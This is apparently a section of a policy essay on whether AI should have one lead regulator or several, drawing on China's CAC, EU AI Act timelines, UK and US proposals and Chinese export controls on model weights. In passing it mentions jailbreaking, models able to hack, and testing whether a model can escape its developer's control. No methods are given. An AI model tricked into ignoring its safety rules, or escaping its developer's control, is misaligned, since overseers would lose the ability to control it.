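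None of this depends on censorship. Sheehan argues that other countries could use the same kinds of tool for democratic oversight of automated decisions. It also depends only partly on having a single regulator, because any ministry could write the registry into its own rules, although ministries would find it harder to share experience than a form. The registry has not always been simple for companies, some of which had to complete more than five filings for a single app, one for each algorithm. Sheehan also leaves open whether the information it collects is useful.

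### One set of demands and one body to blame

In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues for a British frontier regulator partly because it would be more efficient. If the government wants models to resist jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into ignoring its safety rules, it can make one request to the few companies that train the models or thousands to the businesses that build on them, but those businesses have neither the expertise nor the means to fix the problem. Ritchie compares this to road safety, where some rules cover how people drive and others require every car to have seatbelts. He would keep the existing regulators for the uses of AI and add one for the models.

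Lewis and colleagues expect companies of all sizes to prefer a one-stop shop to several regulators that might give inconsistent answers. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* asks Congress to turn the approach that California, New York and Illinois have developed into a national framework. OpenAI would itself be regulated, so its support is better evidence that a single rulebook suits large developers than that it would protect the public.

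A single regulator also prevents companies from choosing a more lenient one. Cihon and colleagues call this practice "forum shopping" and give examples from diplomacy. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines also changed forums, and they won a treaty banning the weapons. The paper therefore leaves open whether forum shopping does more harm than good.

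The evidence is weaker still within a single legal system, where the law usually decides which authority is responsible. Companies in the EU may have some choice among sandboxes, the supervised schemes in which national authorities let them try out new AI products. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* expects a sandbox's reputation for expertise and resources to affect how attractive it is to companies. If so, authorities would attract companies by being competent rather than lenient.

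The argument about responsibility is stronger. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged replacing ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to agree an amendment to address this. Cihon and colleagues use the case to show what can happen when no central authority manages overlapping treaties.

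AI has produced similar gaps, such as the one that kept Ofcom from investigating images made in the separate Grok service. In the US, Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge complains that existing protections against digital platforms are "scattered among a confusing number of agencies", and that the largest companies can outlast any of them. Ritchie points to Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company restricted access to it. Anthropic's executives decided which businesses could use it first. The UK's AI Security Institute examined the model, but the British government had no formal say in that decision. If a regulator had made the decision, Parliament could have questioned the regulator about it.

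### What its advocates would build

*Annotated Bibliography* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) lists more than 20 works that propose or analyse a new American regulator for AI and other digital technology. In 2016 Andrew Tutt, then a Justice Department lawyer, called for an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for algorithms, with the power to keep an algorithm off the market until trials had shown that it was safe and effective. China's filing procedure also requires approval before launch, but its test is whether content is acceptable.

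The Digital Platform Commission that Public Knowledge set out in detail in 2025 would have a wider remit. The independent commission would write rules for digital platforms and AI tools, do its own research and take companies to court. The group argued that creating a new agency under a new law, though difficult, was better than stretching an old law or agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Public Knowledge Pushes for Digital Platform Regulator* (2025).

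Several proposals from 2026 focus on frontier models. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) proposes requiring every such model to have a licence from one designated government body. A neutral technical agency such as NIST would set the standards, and approved independent auditors would check the models against them. An audit would count as approved after a set time, so officials could not block a model by doing nothing, whereas the CAC can block one by withholding a number. The standards would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

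Beier and MacCarthy are also arguing partly for legal limits on the central control that the US already exercises without a licensing law. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified. Ritchie recounts that the government also cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable model after its release. Beier and MacCarthy call the current practice a "secretive, ad hoc licensing system" and want Congress to replace it with public rules that bind the executive.

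ARI's own plan would cover a handful of developers that had trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI admits that computing power is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, and it wants the regulator to move to a definition based on capabilities. The government would set minimum standards for each developer's safety policy. To check compliance, one team would test the models and another would examine the company's practices, much as the Federal Reserve permanently supervises the largest banks. Testing can reveal that a company did nothing after its model crossed a danger threshold, while an examination can reveal that the company never ran the tests itself. The government would use the findings to set the next round of standards, which is the kind of learning that Sheehan describes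 in China. ARI would concentrate authority in the federal government but would accept either a single agency or several.

In the UK, *From Turing to Tomorrow* proposes an expert frontier regulator with enforcement powers. Companies would have to keep risks to society tolerable, protect their models from theft and give regulators and users relevant information, but could largely choose how. The campaign group ControlAI would turn the AI Security Institute into the regulator. Ritchie, who co-wrote the chapter, would keep the institute and the regulator separate and limit what information they could share, because developers might stop sharing information with an institute that could punish them. His version protects the institute's access but loses some of the advantage of having all the experts in one place. Holmes, in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, proposes a looser arrangement,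 in which an AI Authority would coordinate the existing regulators and look for gaps between them.

### If the one body gets it wrong

The case for one lead regulator assumes that the chosen body has, or can acquire, the right expertise. An existing agency may have skills suited to an older problem. Sheehan warned in 2023 that the CAC's lead could weaken as regulation moved beyond online content to areas such as self-driving cars and frontier research. A new agency would have to recruit, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that a government monopoly could do this well, given fixed pay scales and slow hiring. It expects competing private bodies to do better. Those obstacles would affect several government agencies as much as one, so they are an argument against government regulation more than against concentrating it in one agency.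 To address them, ARI proposes giving the examiners dedicated funding and special hiring powers.

The body must also have the right goals and keep them. Cihon and colleagues note that a central institution gives lobbyists a single target. Dividing authority does not guarantee protection, however, since powerful interests can afford to send people to every forum and smaller ones cannot. *Transparency Recommendations for Regulatory Regimes of Digital Platforms* describes a significant risk of partisan abuse in a single digital regulator, because its decisions would closely affect disputes over social media. A regulator confined to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control would judge speech less often, though a government could still use it to favour or punish particular companies. Supporters have not settled how to prevent this. Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026), in *A Research Agenda to Inform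 Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator*, list industry capture and changes of administration among their open questions.

Another objection is that a single regulator is a single point of failure. Cihon and colleagues accept much of this. A central body's mistakes affect everything it oversees, whereas a divided system fails as badly only if all its parts fail at once. An ineffective central body can also make it harder to set up a better one, so they warn that a bad design could be worse than fragmentation. Nguyen and colleagues add a risk specific to AI: an organisation with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

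Advocates reply that good design can contain the damage. Cihon and colleagues suggest regular renegotiation and sunset clauses, which end an arrangement unless lawmakers renew it. ARI's plan would expire after nine years unless Congress reauthorised it. It would let senior officials halt a dangerous model at once, but their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the developer could appeal.

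Other authorities can also act when the central one does not. Public Knowledge's *Digital Regulator Proposal Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) says that Congress should leave the powers of existing agencies and the states in place, in case the new regulator fails to act or abuses its position. That answers the charge well, but it makes the new body a lead regulator rather than the sole one, and companies would again face demands from several authorities. ARI tries to limit that burden by letting a developer that meets the federal standards automatically satisfy any equivalent or weaker state requirement, so only stricter state laws would add to its duties.

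## The case for several regulators

Public Knowledge would keep the existing agencies and the states as a backup in case its new commission failed. Defenders of divided oversight want those bodies to be the main regulators. They think most harm from AI arises where people use it, such as in a hospital, a bank or a car. They doubt that a single office could know all those settings well and would not trust it with power over all of them.

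### Knowing the field

Sector regulators can apply what they already know to products that contain a language model. Medicines regulators have spent decades learning how a treatment that did well in a trial can still hurt patients outside it, and aviation regulators know how pilots react when an automated system suddenly hands back control.

Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, found this advantage in the American approach. They wrote that the EU's law is coherent, but its abstract language leaves the hard work of applying general rules to particular cases still to be done. The US lacked that coherence but had experienced specialists who could turn goals into clearer and quicker enforcement. Their American example was President Biden's short-lived executive order, which coordinated more than 100 tasks across over 50 federal bodies, so they were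 judging the approach's design more than its results.

There is also a technical reason to want regulators close to where AI is used. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that the developers of a general-purpose system cannot foresee or test everything people will do with it. The businesses that adopt it may know too little about its design to see how it could go wrong in their own setting. A regulator that already inspects those businesses is better placed to notice such problems.

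### A second chance to catch a mistake

In a 1969 article, Martin Landau, then at the City University of New York, defended redundancy in public administration, where reformers tended to treat any overlap between agencies as waste. He began with an emergency landing in which the pilot used other features of his plane to make up for a rudder problem. An airliner is reliable, Landau wrote, because it is "a very redundant system".

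If two regulators each miss one dangerous fault in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same fault only one time in a hundred. But two agencies that both rely on the developer's own test report will tend to overlook the same things, so the second adds little.

Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, suggest that if the federal bureau responsible for offshore drilling safety failed to enforce its standards, a Coast Guard inspection might still show that a rig was unsafe. Similarly, when the separate Grok service fell outside Ofcom's remit in the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office could still investigate the company behind it, though only over its use of personal data.

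Regulators provide redundancy only where their powers overlap, however many of them a country has. The argument from expertise is mostly about regulators that cover different fields. If the medicines regulator misses a fault in a diagnostic program, the financial regulator will not find it.

### Trying things out in one state

In 1932 the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis described American states as laboratories that could try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Utah is now doing this with AI that prescribes medicine. It had already let one company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs for chronic conditions. On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

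The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and Utah loosens the supervision in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample. If the AI prescribes badly, the damage is limited to acne treatments in one state, and the other 49 states can learn from it.

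Utah's method suits products whose harms stay in the state where they are used. It is harder to apply to frontier models, because a model can help someone attack a power grid far from the state whose rules failed to stop it. The leading developers also operate nationally, so they have reason to adopt one set of practices that satisfies the strictest state, which leaves little variation to learn from.

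### Harder to capture or frighten

A company that wants lenient treatment has to win over each regulator that can act against it. Freeman and Rossi accept that this should make capture harder, and that an agency better able to resist it may make up for one that cannot. Overlapping agencies can also alert legislators to problems, since each has some interest in pointing out what another has neglected.

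But the effect depends on how the law combines the regulators' powers. If every agency must agree before any of them can act, capturing one may be enough to block them all. Even without a formal veto, companies can use one regulator against another. Freeman and Rossi cite some accounts of the 2008 financial crisis in which banks appealed to sympathetic officials in one agency to counteract a more aggressive agency. Dividing oversight protects the public best when each regulator can investigate and punish on its own.

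It also matters who can dismiss the regulators. A US president who wants to spare a favoured AI company can put pressure on several federal agencies at once, because he appoints their leaders. He cannot dismiss California's attorney general, who is elected by the state's voters.

### Keeping speech away from licensing

Defenders of divided oversight can also point to what China's lead regulator, the CAC, was created to do. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *How China Regulates Tech*, that the CAC's main aim is to keep online services politically aligned with communist values. Since 2018, well before its first AI rules, the CAC has required security assessments of services that could mobilise public opinion.

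An office with this priority now decides whether a chatbot can open to the Chinese public, even one that people will mostly use to write code or plan holidays. A company waiting for approval has a strong incentive to make its model more cautious about politics than the written rules require. A democratic regulator that both licensed models and policed speech would have some of the same leverage, even if it did not intend to use it.

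Freeman and Rossi describe a comparable separation in American workplace safety, where one agency sets and enforces the standards and a separate commission hears the cases against employers. They think the two should generally stay apart. But separating control over speech from licensing requires only two bodies. A single frontier AI regulator would fully answer the objection if it had no authority over content, a condition Ofcom fails because it enforces the Online Safety Act.

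### Swings between leniency and crackdown

In her wider work, Zhang describes a Chinese system in which every regulator looks to the same leaders and technology policy swings between long periods of neglect and sudden campaigns. *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang, 2022) traces these swings to a hierarchy in which the top leaders hold the power but chronically lack information.

She explained the mechanism to Hendrix. While the leadership favours an industry, or has not made its wishes clear, agencies do very little because intervening risks contradicting their superiors, and problems build up. When the leadership signals a change, agencies rush to prove their loyalty and do too much. Reports of the damage then lose accuracy as they pass up through several layers of officials, and by the time they reach the top, the correction has to be abrupt as well.

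Zhang's main example is the crackdown on internet companies that began in late 2020. After years of tolerance, the government stopped the share offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before its launch. Zhang thinks the financial regulators had good grounds. Ant was presenting itself as a technology company to avoid the requirements for financial firms, although it was large enough to endanger the financial system. Other agencies then joined in. On Christmas Eve the competition regulator announced in one sentence that it was investigating Alibaba, the e-commerce company, whose shares fell more than 13% the next trading day, wiping out over $100 billion in value. Four months later the regulator fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and the shares rose on the news. By March 2022, according to Zhang's book *High Wire*, China's technology giants had lost $2 trillion in value from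 their peak a year earlier. By then the government had begun to signal that it would ease off.

Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, expected AI to follow the same course. The Chinese state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little wish to restrain them. She judged that the 2023 measures on generative AI gave the public little protection and mainly signalled government support for the industry. She saw a danger that regulation would lag until an accident or even a disaster, and told Hendrix that she expected lax rules until "something really bad happened". The CAC has since added labelling rules, companion rules and an enforcement campaign. This looks more like gradual tightening than a swing, but her prediction was about what follows a serious accident.

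This helps the case for several regulators less than it first appears to. Several Chinese agencies took part in the crackdown, but their number did not moderate it because they were all responding to the same signal. Zhang also sees the pattern in American policy towards Chinese technology. Trump tried to ban TikTok, the issue faded after he left office, and a law revived it in the 2024 election year, by which time Trump had changed his mind. She blames presidents' wide discretion over national security, which the courts do little to oversee. Her evidence therefore counts against regulators that all depend on one leader, however many there are.

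### Coordination instead of merger

Divided oversight causes duplication and confusion. Freeman and Rossi acknowledge the problem, quoting President Obama's joke that the Interior Department is in charge of salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department in salt water. Fifteen federal agencies had a part in food safety, and in 2008 Congress's auditors found inconsistent oversight, poor coordination and inefficient use of resources.

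They doubt that merging agencies is usually the solution, because a merger often just moves disputes between agencies inside a single one. Congress also rarely agrees to mergers, since its committees and the agencies' clients both want to keep what they have. When it did agree, after the attacks of September 2001, it combined functions from more than forty agencies in the Department of Homeland Security. Disputes over drug trafficking and immigration persisted, and auditors warned that the arrangements for drug investigations could duplicate work and even endanger officers.

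Freeman and Rossi would rather keep the agencies separate and have them coordinate more closely. Consultation is the mildest tool, and Congress can strengthen it by degrees. A law may allow one agency to ask another's opinion. It may also require the agency to respond publicly, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does when it publishes other departments' comments on its pesticide rules alongside its own response. The federal energy regulator must follow other agencies' recommendations on hydropower licences unless it finds they conflict with the law. In the strictest version, an agency cannot act without another's consent, which brings back the problem of vetoes.

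Agencies can also sign agreements that divide up the work. These are easy to make, but agencies can easily ignore them because courts generally won't enforce them and many are never published. In 2006 nine US federal agencies agreed on how to handle permits for power lines across federal land, but applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. A second agreement in 2009 gave each project a lead agency, set deadlines and created one shared record.

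The most ambitious tool is a joint rule. In 2009 American carmakers faced fuel economy standards from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, greenhouse gas standards from the EPA, and California's own greenhouse gas standards, which thirteen other states had copied. The two federal agencies wrote their standards together. They pooled data and examined each other's cost estimates, and the highway agency revised parts of its model using the EPA's research, though each agency kept its own model. Carmakers could then build one national fleet, and California agreed to treat compliance with the federal rule as compliance with its own. AI regulators could write joint rules for safety testing, so that a developer could prepare one set of evidence for all of them.

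The agencies produced that rule only because the White House pressed them to, and joint rules made up only 3.9% of federal rules in 2010. Freeman and Rossi concede that when agencies refuse to cooperate, somebody above them has to settle the matter. The president can do some of this through the White House office that reviews major regulations. For finance, Congress created a council of regulators under the treasury secretary. Giving the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum this kind of authority would bring it closer to a lead regulator, though its members would keep their own powers.

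### Models that belong to no sector

The case for several regulators is weakest for frontier models themselves. A medicines regulator can reject a diagnostic program built on a general-purpose model, but it has no reason to find out whether the same model can break into a bank's network or escape its developer's control. A financial regulator might care about the bank but have no one able to run the test. Hadfield and Clark think governments are already short of technical capacity, and dividing the few available experts among many small bodies would make the shortage worse.

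One reply is that regulators could share the testing but still make their own decisions. The highway agency used the EPA's research without repeating it, and sector regulators could likewise use one technical body's evaluations. The AI Security Institute and CAISI could fill that role if they could test models without developers' consent, though this would give them much of the power that advocates of a frontier regulator want. The EU already comes close to this arrangement by overseeing models separately from their uses.

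Hadfield and Clark propose to find the missing expertise outside government. A government would set the result it wanted, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars. It would license private regulators, require companies to hire one, and audit whether the regulators achieved that result. Competition would encourage these regulators to develop automated tools for checking AI, which Hadfield and Clark think governments are unlikely to build. A private regulator could hold licences from many countries or states, so a small jurisdiction would not need a laboratory of its own.

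Clark works for Anthropic, which such a regime could cover. A company that chooses and pays its regulator has an incentive to pick a lenient one, and the plan relies on government audits to prevent that. These audits suit harms that are frequent enough to count. Officials can compare accident rates among self-driving cars, but they cannot wait for several AI-assisted attacks on power grids to learn which private regulator was too lenient.

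## The argument that China's system is less unified than it looks

A third view is that China is a poor example of concentrated oversight, because the CAC leads AI regulation but does not control all of it. The arguments for one regulator and for several both use China as that example. Legal 500 describes China as having a "multi-agency regulatory system rather than a dedicated AI regulator". If that is right, China's fast rule-making and sudden crackdowns cannot show what a single AI regulator would do in another country.

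### The other names on the rules

Seven bodies issued the 2023 measures on generative AI. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) lists them as the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. Four bodies, including the market regulator, issued the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms.

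Several of these bodies have powers over AI companies that the CAC lacks. The Ministry of Public Security handles criminal cases, including AI-enabled fraud and deepfake offences. The market regulator deals with unfair competition and misled consumers, and has recently acted against businesses that exploited the names of well-known AI products. Health, medical products and financial regulators supervise AI in their own fields, according to Legal 500. A Chinese company selling diagnostic software therefore faces a specialist regulator, much as a British or American one would.

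The CAC also depends on others for technical standards. The tests in its filing process are set by a national standard, and the Standardisation Administration issues national standards. It issued 27 on AI in 2025. The industry ministry helps to write national standards. The law firm HSF Kramer lists the ministry first among the issuers of the June 2024 guidelines for AI industry standards, and lists the CAC after it, under the CAC's party name.

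The industry ministry also helped issue rules on ethics review, which took effect in March 2026. Organisations must set up internal ethics committees, and outside experts may have to review riskier work, such as highly autonomous AI for safety-critical settings. The CAC's generative AI measures do not cover research that never reaches the public, so an ethics committee may review a project long before the CAC has a service to examine.

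### Provinces with their own interests

Cheng and Lim argue that the central government sets the goals for AI while local governments have considerable freedom in carrying them out. Local officials use subsidies, tax breaks and selective oversight more than rigid enforcement. Cheng and Lim rely on public documents, such as company constitutions and procurement contracts, and do not claim to capture every channel of state influence. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls the result "managed pluralism", in which companies compete under conditions set by the state, as do provinces and cities that want talent and investment.

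The CAC's provincial branches do the first review of filings, and a province may also be trying to attract the company whose model its branch is reviewing. The second review in Beijing limits how far a branch could favour a local company. The lighter registration route, which is the fastest-growing part of the system, has no second review, so the national office has the least direct control there.

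### Who controls the weights

The clearest gap in the CAC's authority is the export of frontier models. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export control catalogue. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require a licence to export the other 26.

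Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the tests for large models. The core technology of a model would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world

The first figure matches the one ARI proposed for its American regulator. Separately, a company would need a licence to export a model trained on data that the state classes as "important", and could not export one trained on "core" data at all. The draft would also ban exports of AI that generates malicious code and restrict exports of AI that helps find software vulnerabilities.

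An export here means a transfer of the technology itself. Selling it, licensing it for use abroad or letting a foreign owner take control would count, according to the commerce ministry's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Installing a restricted model on computers overseas would also count, though a company using its own cloud there could get a licence automatically. Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through apps and programming interfaces without a licence.

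The draft is milder than its thresholds suggest. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that technology that is already public would be exempt. New open-source releases would get automatic licences. Rong counts three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. Only ERNIE is closed, so the exemption for public technology wouldn't cover it. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that the commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about tighter controls that would limit foreigners' downloads of model weights, the files that contain a trained model's parameters.

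One part has been in force since the day of the announcement. Companies must register covered exports on the commerce ministry's platform and judge for themselves whether a technology is covered. According to the state-media commentary *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered and then went ahead with open-source releases and foreign licences.

The CAC has no equivalent power. It can keep a chatbot from the Chinese public and review certain transfers of data abroad, but the Foreign Trade Law puts the commerce ministry in charge of the export catalogue, working with other departments. A laboratory that licensed its weights only to foreign customers and offered no public service in China would have no chatbot to file with the CAC, but under the draft it could still need the commerce ministry's permission. In its published answers, the ministry names the science ministry as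 its partner and refers to other departments only in general terms. It does not mention the CAC, which may have been among them.

### The planning agency and the security ministry

The NDRC can stop a foreign company from buying a Chinese one, a power the CAC lacks. In December 2025 Meta announced that it would pay $2 billion to $2.5 billion for Manus, a developer of AI agents that had moved from China to Singapore that summer. In April 2026 the NDRC's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus said in August that it was independent again. Rong thinks the case was an important reason for the export controls that followed.

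The NDRC now also speaks publicly about AI safety. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that Wang also promised transition periods for companies, sandboxes for particular industries and regular reviews of the rules. Developers would have to manage risks more closely and disclose incidents and vulnerabilities.

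An official from the NDRC, the planning agency, made the announcement, which covers much of what a lead AI regulator would normally handle. Neither the NDRC nor the CAC can pass a law. That is a matter for the National People's Congress, which put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026. A statute could give the CAC's filing system a firmer legal basis, which the CAC can't do alone. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), the legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin recommend eventually moving the rules on algorithm registration and security assessment into higher-level legislation to give them more authority.

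In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, with stronger security reviews and a platform to monitor dangers and give early warning. Some of his concerns, such as political rumours, are close to the CAC's own, but others, such as foreign intelligence agencies using AI to collect secrets, belong to his ministry, which, unlike the CAC, can investigate espionage. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) names no agency that would run the platform. Chen's article shows a second powerful security body taking an interest in how China supervises AI, though it is hard to read as an attack on the CAC, which publishes the magazine it appeared in.

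### Proposals for a national AI office

Some Chinese scholars have proposed that a specialised body lead AI oversight. In August 2023 a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led by Zhou Hui, published a model AI law. Article 12 would make a "National AI Office" responsible for AI development and management, with AI departments in the provinces and larger cities. Other ministries and the military would cooperate within their own remits. The article does not mention the CAC or specify the new office's place in the government.

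The office would take over much of what the CAC now does. DigiChina's translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), lists duties that include writing rules, organising standards, monitoring risks, handling complaints and investigating violations. The office would also lead the drafting of a "negative list" of sensitive AI products and services, which no one could develop or provide without a permit. It would have 45 days to decide on a complete application, with a possible 10-day extension, and would have to explain any refusal in writing. Providers of anything not on the list would only have to file within 10 working days of starting a service.

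The model law's permit process would have different deadlines from the CAC's and would also apply earlier. The CAC examines an AI model when a company wants to open it to the public, whereas the model law would require a permit before research and development on a listed product began. Fines for serious violations of the model law could reach 50 million yuan or 4% of a company's previous year's revenue, far more than the fines in the CAC's AI rules.

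A new office would not have ended the overlaps. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted in DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) that the draft left unclear how the negative list would relate to the science ministry's ethics reviews. The draft also has no official standing. In the same forum, Graham Webster recalled that scholars at the academy wrote a draft privacy law in 2005 at a government office's request, and that little of it survived in the law China adopted in 2021.

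The team has kept working on the idea. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) retained the negative list and addressed the design of regulatory bodies. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* again combines licences with a registry and, according to its summary, includes an "institutional design agenda". In 2026, Legal 500 still lists a dedicated AI regulator among the academy's proposals. Its account of a rival draft, by scholars at China University of Political Science and Law and elsewhere, emphasises risk levels, liability and closer control of advanced systems, and mentions no new regulator.

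Zhi (who works at the same academy as Zhou Hui's team) and Dai prefer to regulate sector by sector first and pass a national law when conditions allow. Chinese experts therefore differ on how far to centralise AI oversight and on whether it needs a dedicated body. In these proposals, the scholars do not openly call an internet content regulator the wrong choice for overseeing AI. But those who proposed a National AI Office would have had little reason to do so if they were satisfied with the CAC in that role.

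### Whether party rank settles disputes

These divisions may matter less than they seem to. Many governments have several agencies with a stake in AI, but China may differ in having a coordinator with the authority to make them agree. The CAC serves a party commission that brings the main ministries together under Xi Jinping. The US federal government has to go to court to challenge a state's AI law, and in the UK only Parliament could extend Ofcom's powers to the separate Grok service. The party commission could, in principle, settle a comparable dispute very quickly.

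There is some evidence of such settlements. The CAC published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and a milder version in July. The new signatories in July included the planning, science and industry authorities, which have reasons to want a strong AI industry, so the changes look negotiated. The published versions show what changed, but not who demanded it or whether anyone had to appeal to the commission.

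The Manus case is better evidence of speed. Several ministries stepped in within two weeks of Meta's announcement, and a single decision followed about four months later. US attempts to deal with TikTok, by comparison, have spanned three presidential terms and involved an act of Congress and the courts. But the NDRC's investment office issued the Manus decision, and Rong's account does not say which other ministries took part. The case shows that Chinese agencies can act together on an AI company, but not that the CAC coordinates them.

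The export controls are even less transparent. The commerce ministry says it introduced compulsory registration "with approval" (经批准) but does not say whose. The approval could have come from the State Council, the party commission or somewhere else. Chen's appeal for closer coordination among departments suggests that some coordination problems remain, but this is weak evidence because Chinese officials routinely ask for better coordination.

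The third view can also be overstated. For public chatbots, the CAC drafts the rules, tests the models and decides which ones may launch, and no Western body does all of that. China is therefore reasonable evidence about a lead regulator for that kind of product, but much weaker evidence about a single body in charge of all frontier AI, because other Chinese agencies control exports of model weights and foreign takeovers. If those agencies do settle their differences quickly, it is probably because they all answer to the same party leadership, so a democracy could copy all of the CAC's powers and still not resolve such disputes as quickly.

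## Who acts faster: rules, investigations and penalties

The CAC published its draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, and they took effect 126 days later, on 15 August. The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models began 1,564 days later, on 2 August 2025. The Chinese process was more than ten times as fast, but this may reflect how the rules were made as well as China's having a lead regulator, because ministries wrote the Chinese rules while a parliament and 27 governments had to agree on the European law. A regulator that writes rules quickly may also be slow to investigate a company or collect a fine.

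### From first draft to binding rule

The table shows the number of days from the first official draft or bill to the day the duties began. The CAC issued all five of the Chinese rules listed jointly with other ministries.

| Rule | Type | First draft | In force | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: recommendation algorithms | Ministerial rule | 27 Aug 2021 | 1 Mar 2022 | 186 |
| China: deep synthesis | Ministerial rule | 28 Jan 2022 | 10 Jan 2023 | 347 |
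| China: generative AI | Ministerial rule | 11 Apr 2023 | 15 Aug 2023 | 126 |
| China: labelling | Ministerial rule | 14 Sep 2024 | 1 Sep 2025 | 352 |
| China: AI companions | Ministerial rule | 27 Dec 2025 | 15 Jul 2026 | 200 |
| EU AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | Statute | 21 Apr 2021 | 2 Aug 2025 | 1,564 |
| EU AI Act: power to enforce those duties | Statute | 21 Apr 2021 | 2 Aug 2026 | 1,929 |
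| EU AI Act: labelling | Statute | 21 Apr 2021 | 2 Aug 2026 | 1,929 |
| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | Statute | 21 Apr 2021 | 2 Dec 2027 (planned) | 2,416 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products | Statute | 21 Apr 2021 | 2 Aug 2028 (planned) | 2,660 |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI | Statute | 19 Nov 2025 | 27 Jul 2026 | 250 |
| California: companion chatbots | Statute | 30 Jan 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 | 336 |
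| UK Online Safety Act: illegal content | Statute | 17 Mar 2022 | 17 Mar 2025 | 1,096 |
| UK: Ofcom's codes on illegal content | Regulator's code | 9 Nov 2023 | 17 Mar 2025 | 494 |

The generative AI measures, usually cited as the example of Chinese speed, were the fastest of the five. The median was 200 days, and two of the others took almost a year. The CAC had an unusual reason to hurry in 2023, because ChatGPT had made the regulator's three-month-old deep synthesis rules look inadequate.

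The EU's totals include a lot of deliberate waiting. Of the 1,929 days before the Commission could enforce the model duties, 751 came after the EU published the finished AI Act in July 2024. Legislators gave companies about a year to prepare and then another year before anyone could punish them. China's generative AI measures took effect 33 days after they were published. Counting from April 2021 also exaggerates the EU's delay on models, because the Commission's original proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some in June 2023, a little over two years before the model duties began in August 2025.

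China required labelling 11 months before the EU did. 高 notes that the EU required businesses that publish deepfakes to disclose them from 2 August 2026, but gave generators already on its market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks.

California regulated companion chatbots before China did. Its law, which requires a plan for users who talk about suicide and regular reminders to minors that they are talking to a machine, took effect on 1 January 2026. The CAC had published its draft only five days earlier, according to Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China*. China took 136 fewer days than California to bring its draft into force, but it started so much later that its rules took effect six months after California's.

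The EU's longest delays are for high-risk systems. Duties for stand-alone systems, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and moved them to December 2027. Duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028, more than seven years after the original proposal. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, attributes the postponement to industry pressure and concern that the supporting technical frameworks were not ready.

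Yet the Omnibus itself took only 250 days, although it went through both the Parliament and the Council. Legislators had a fixed deadline, and much of what they agreed on was delay. Still, when its institutions want to, the EU can pass a statute about as fast as the CAC makes a rule.

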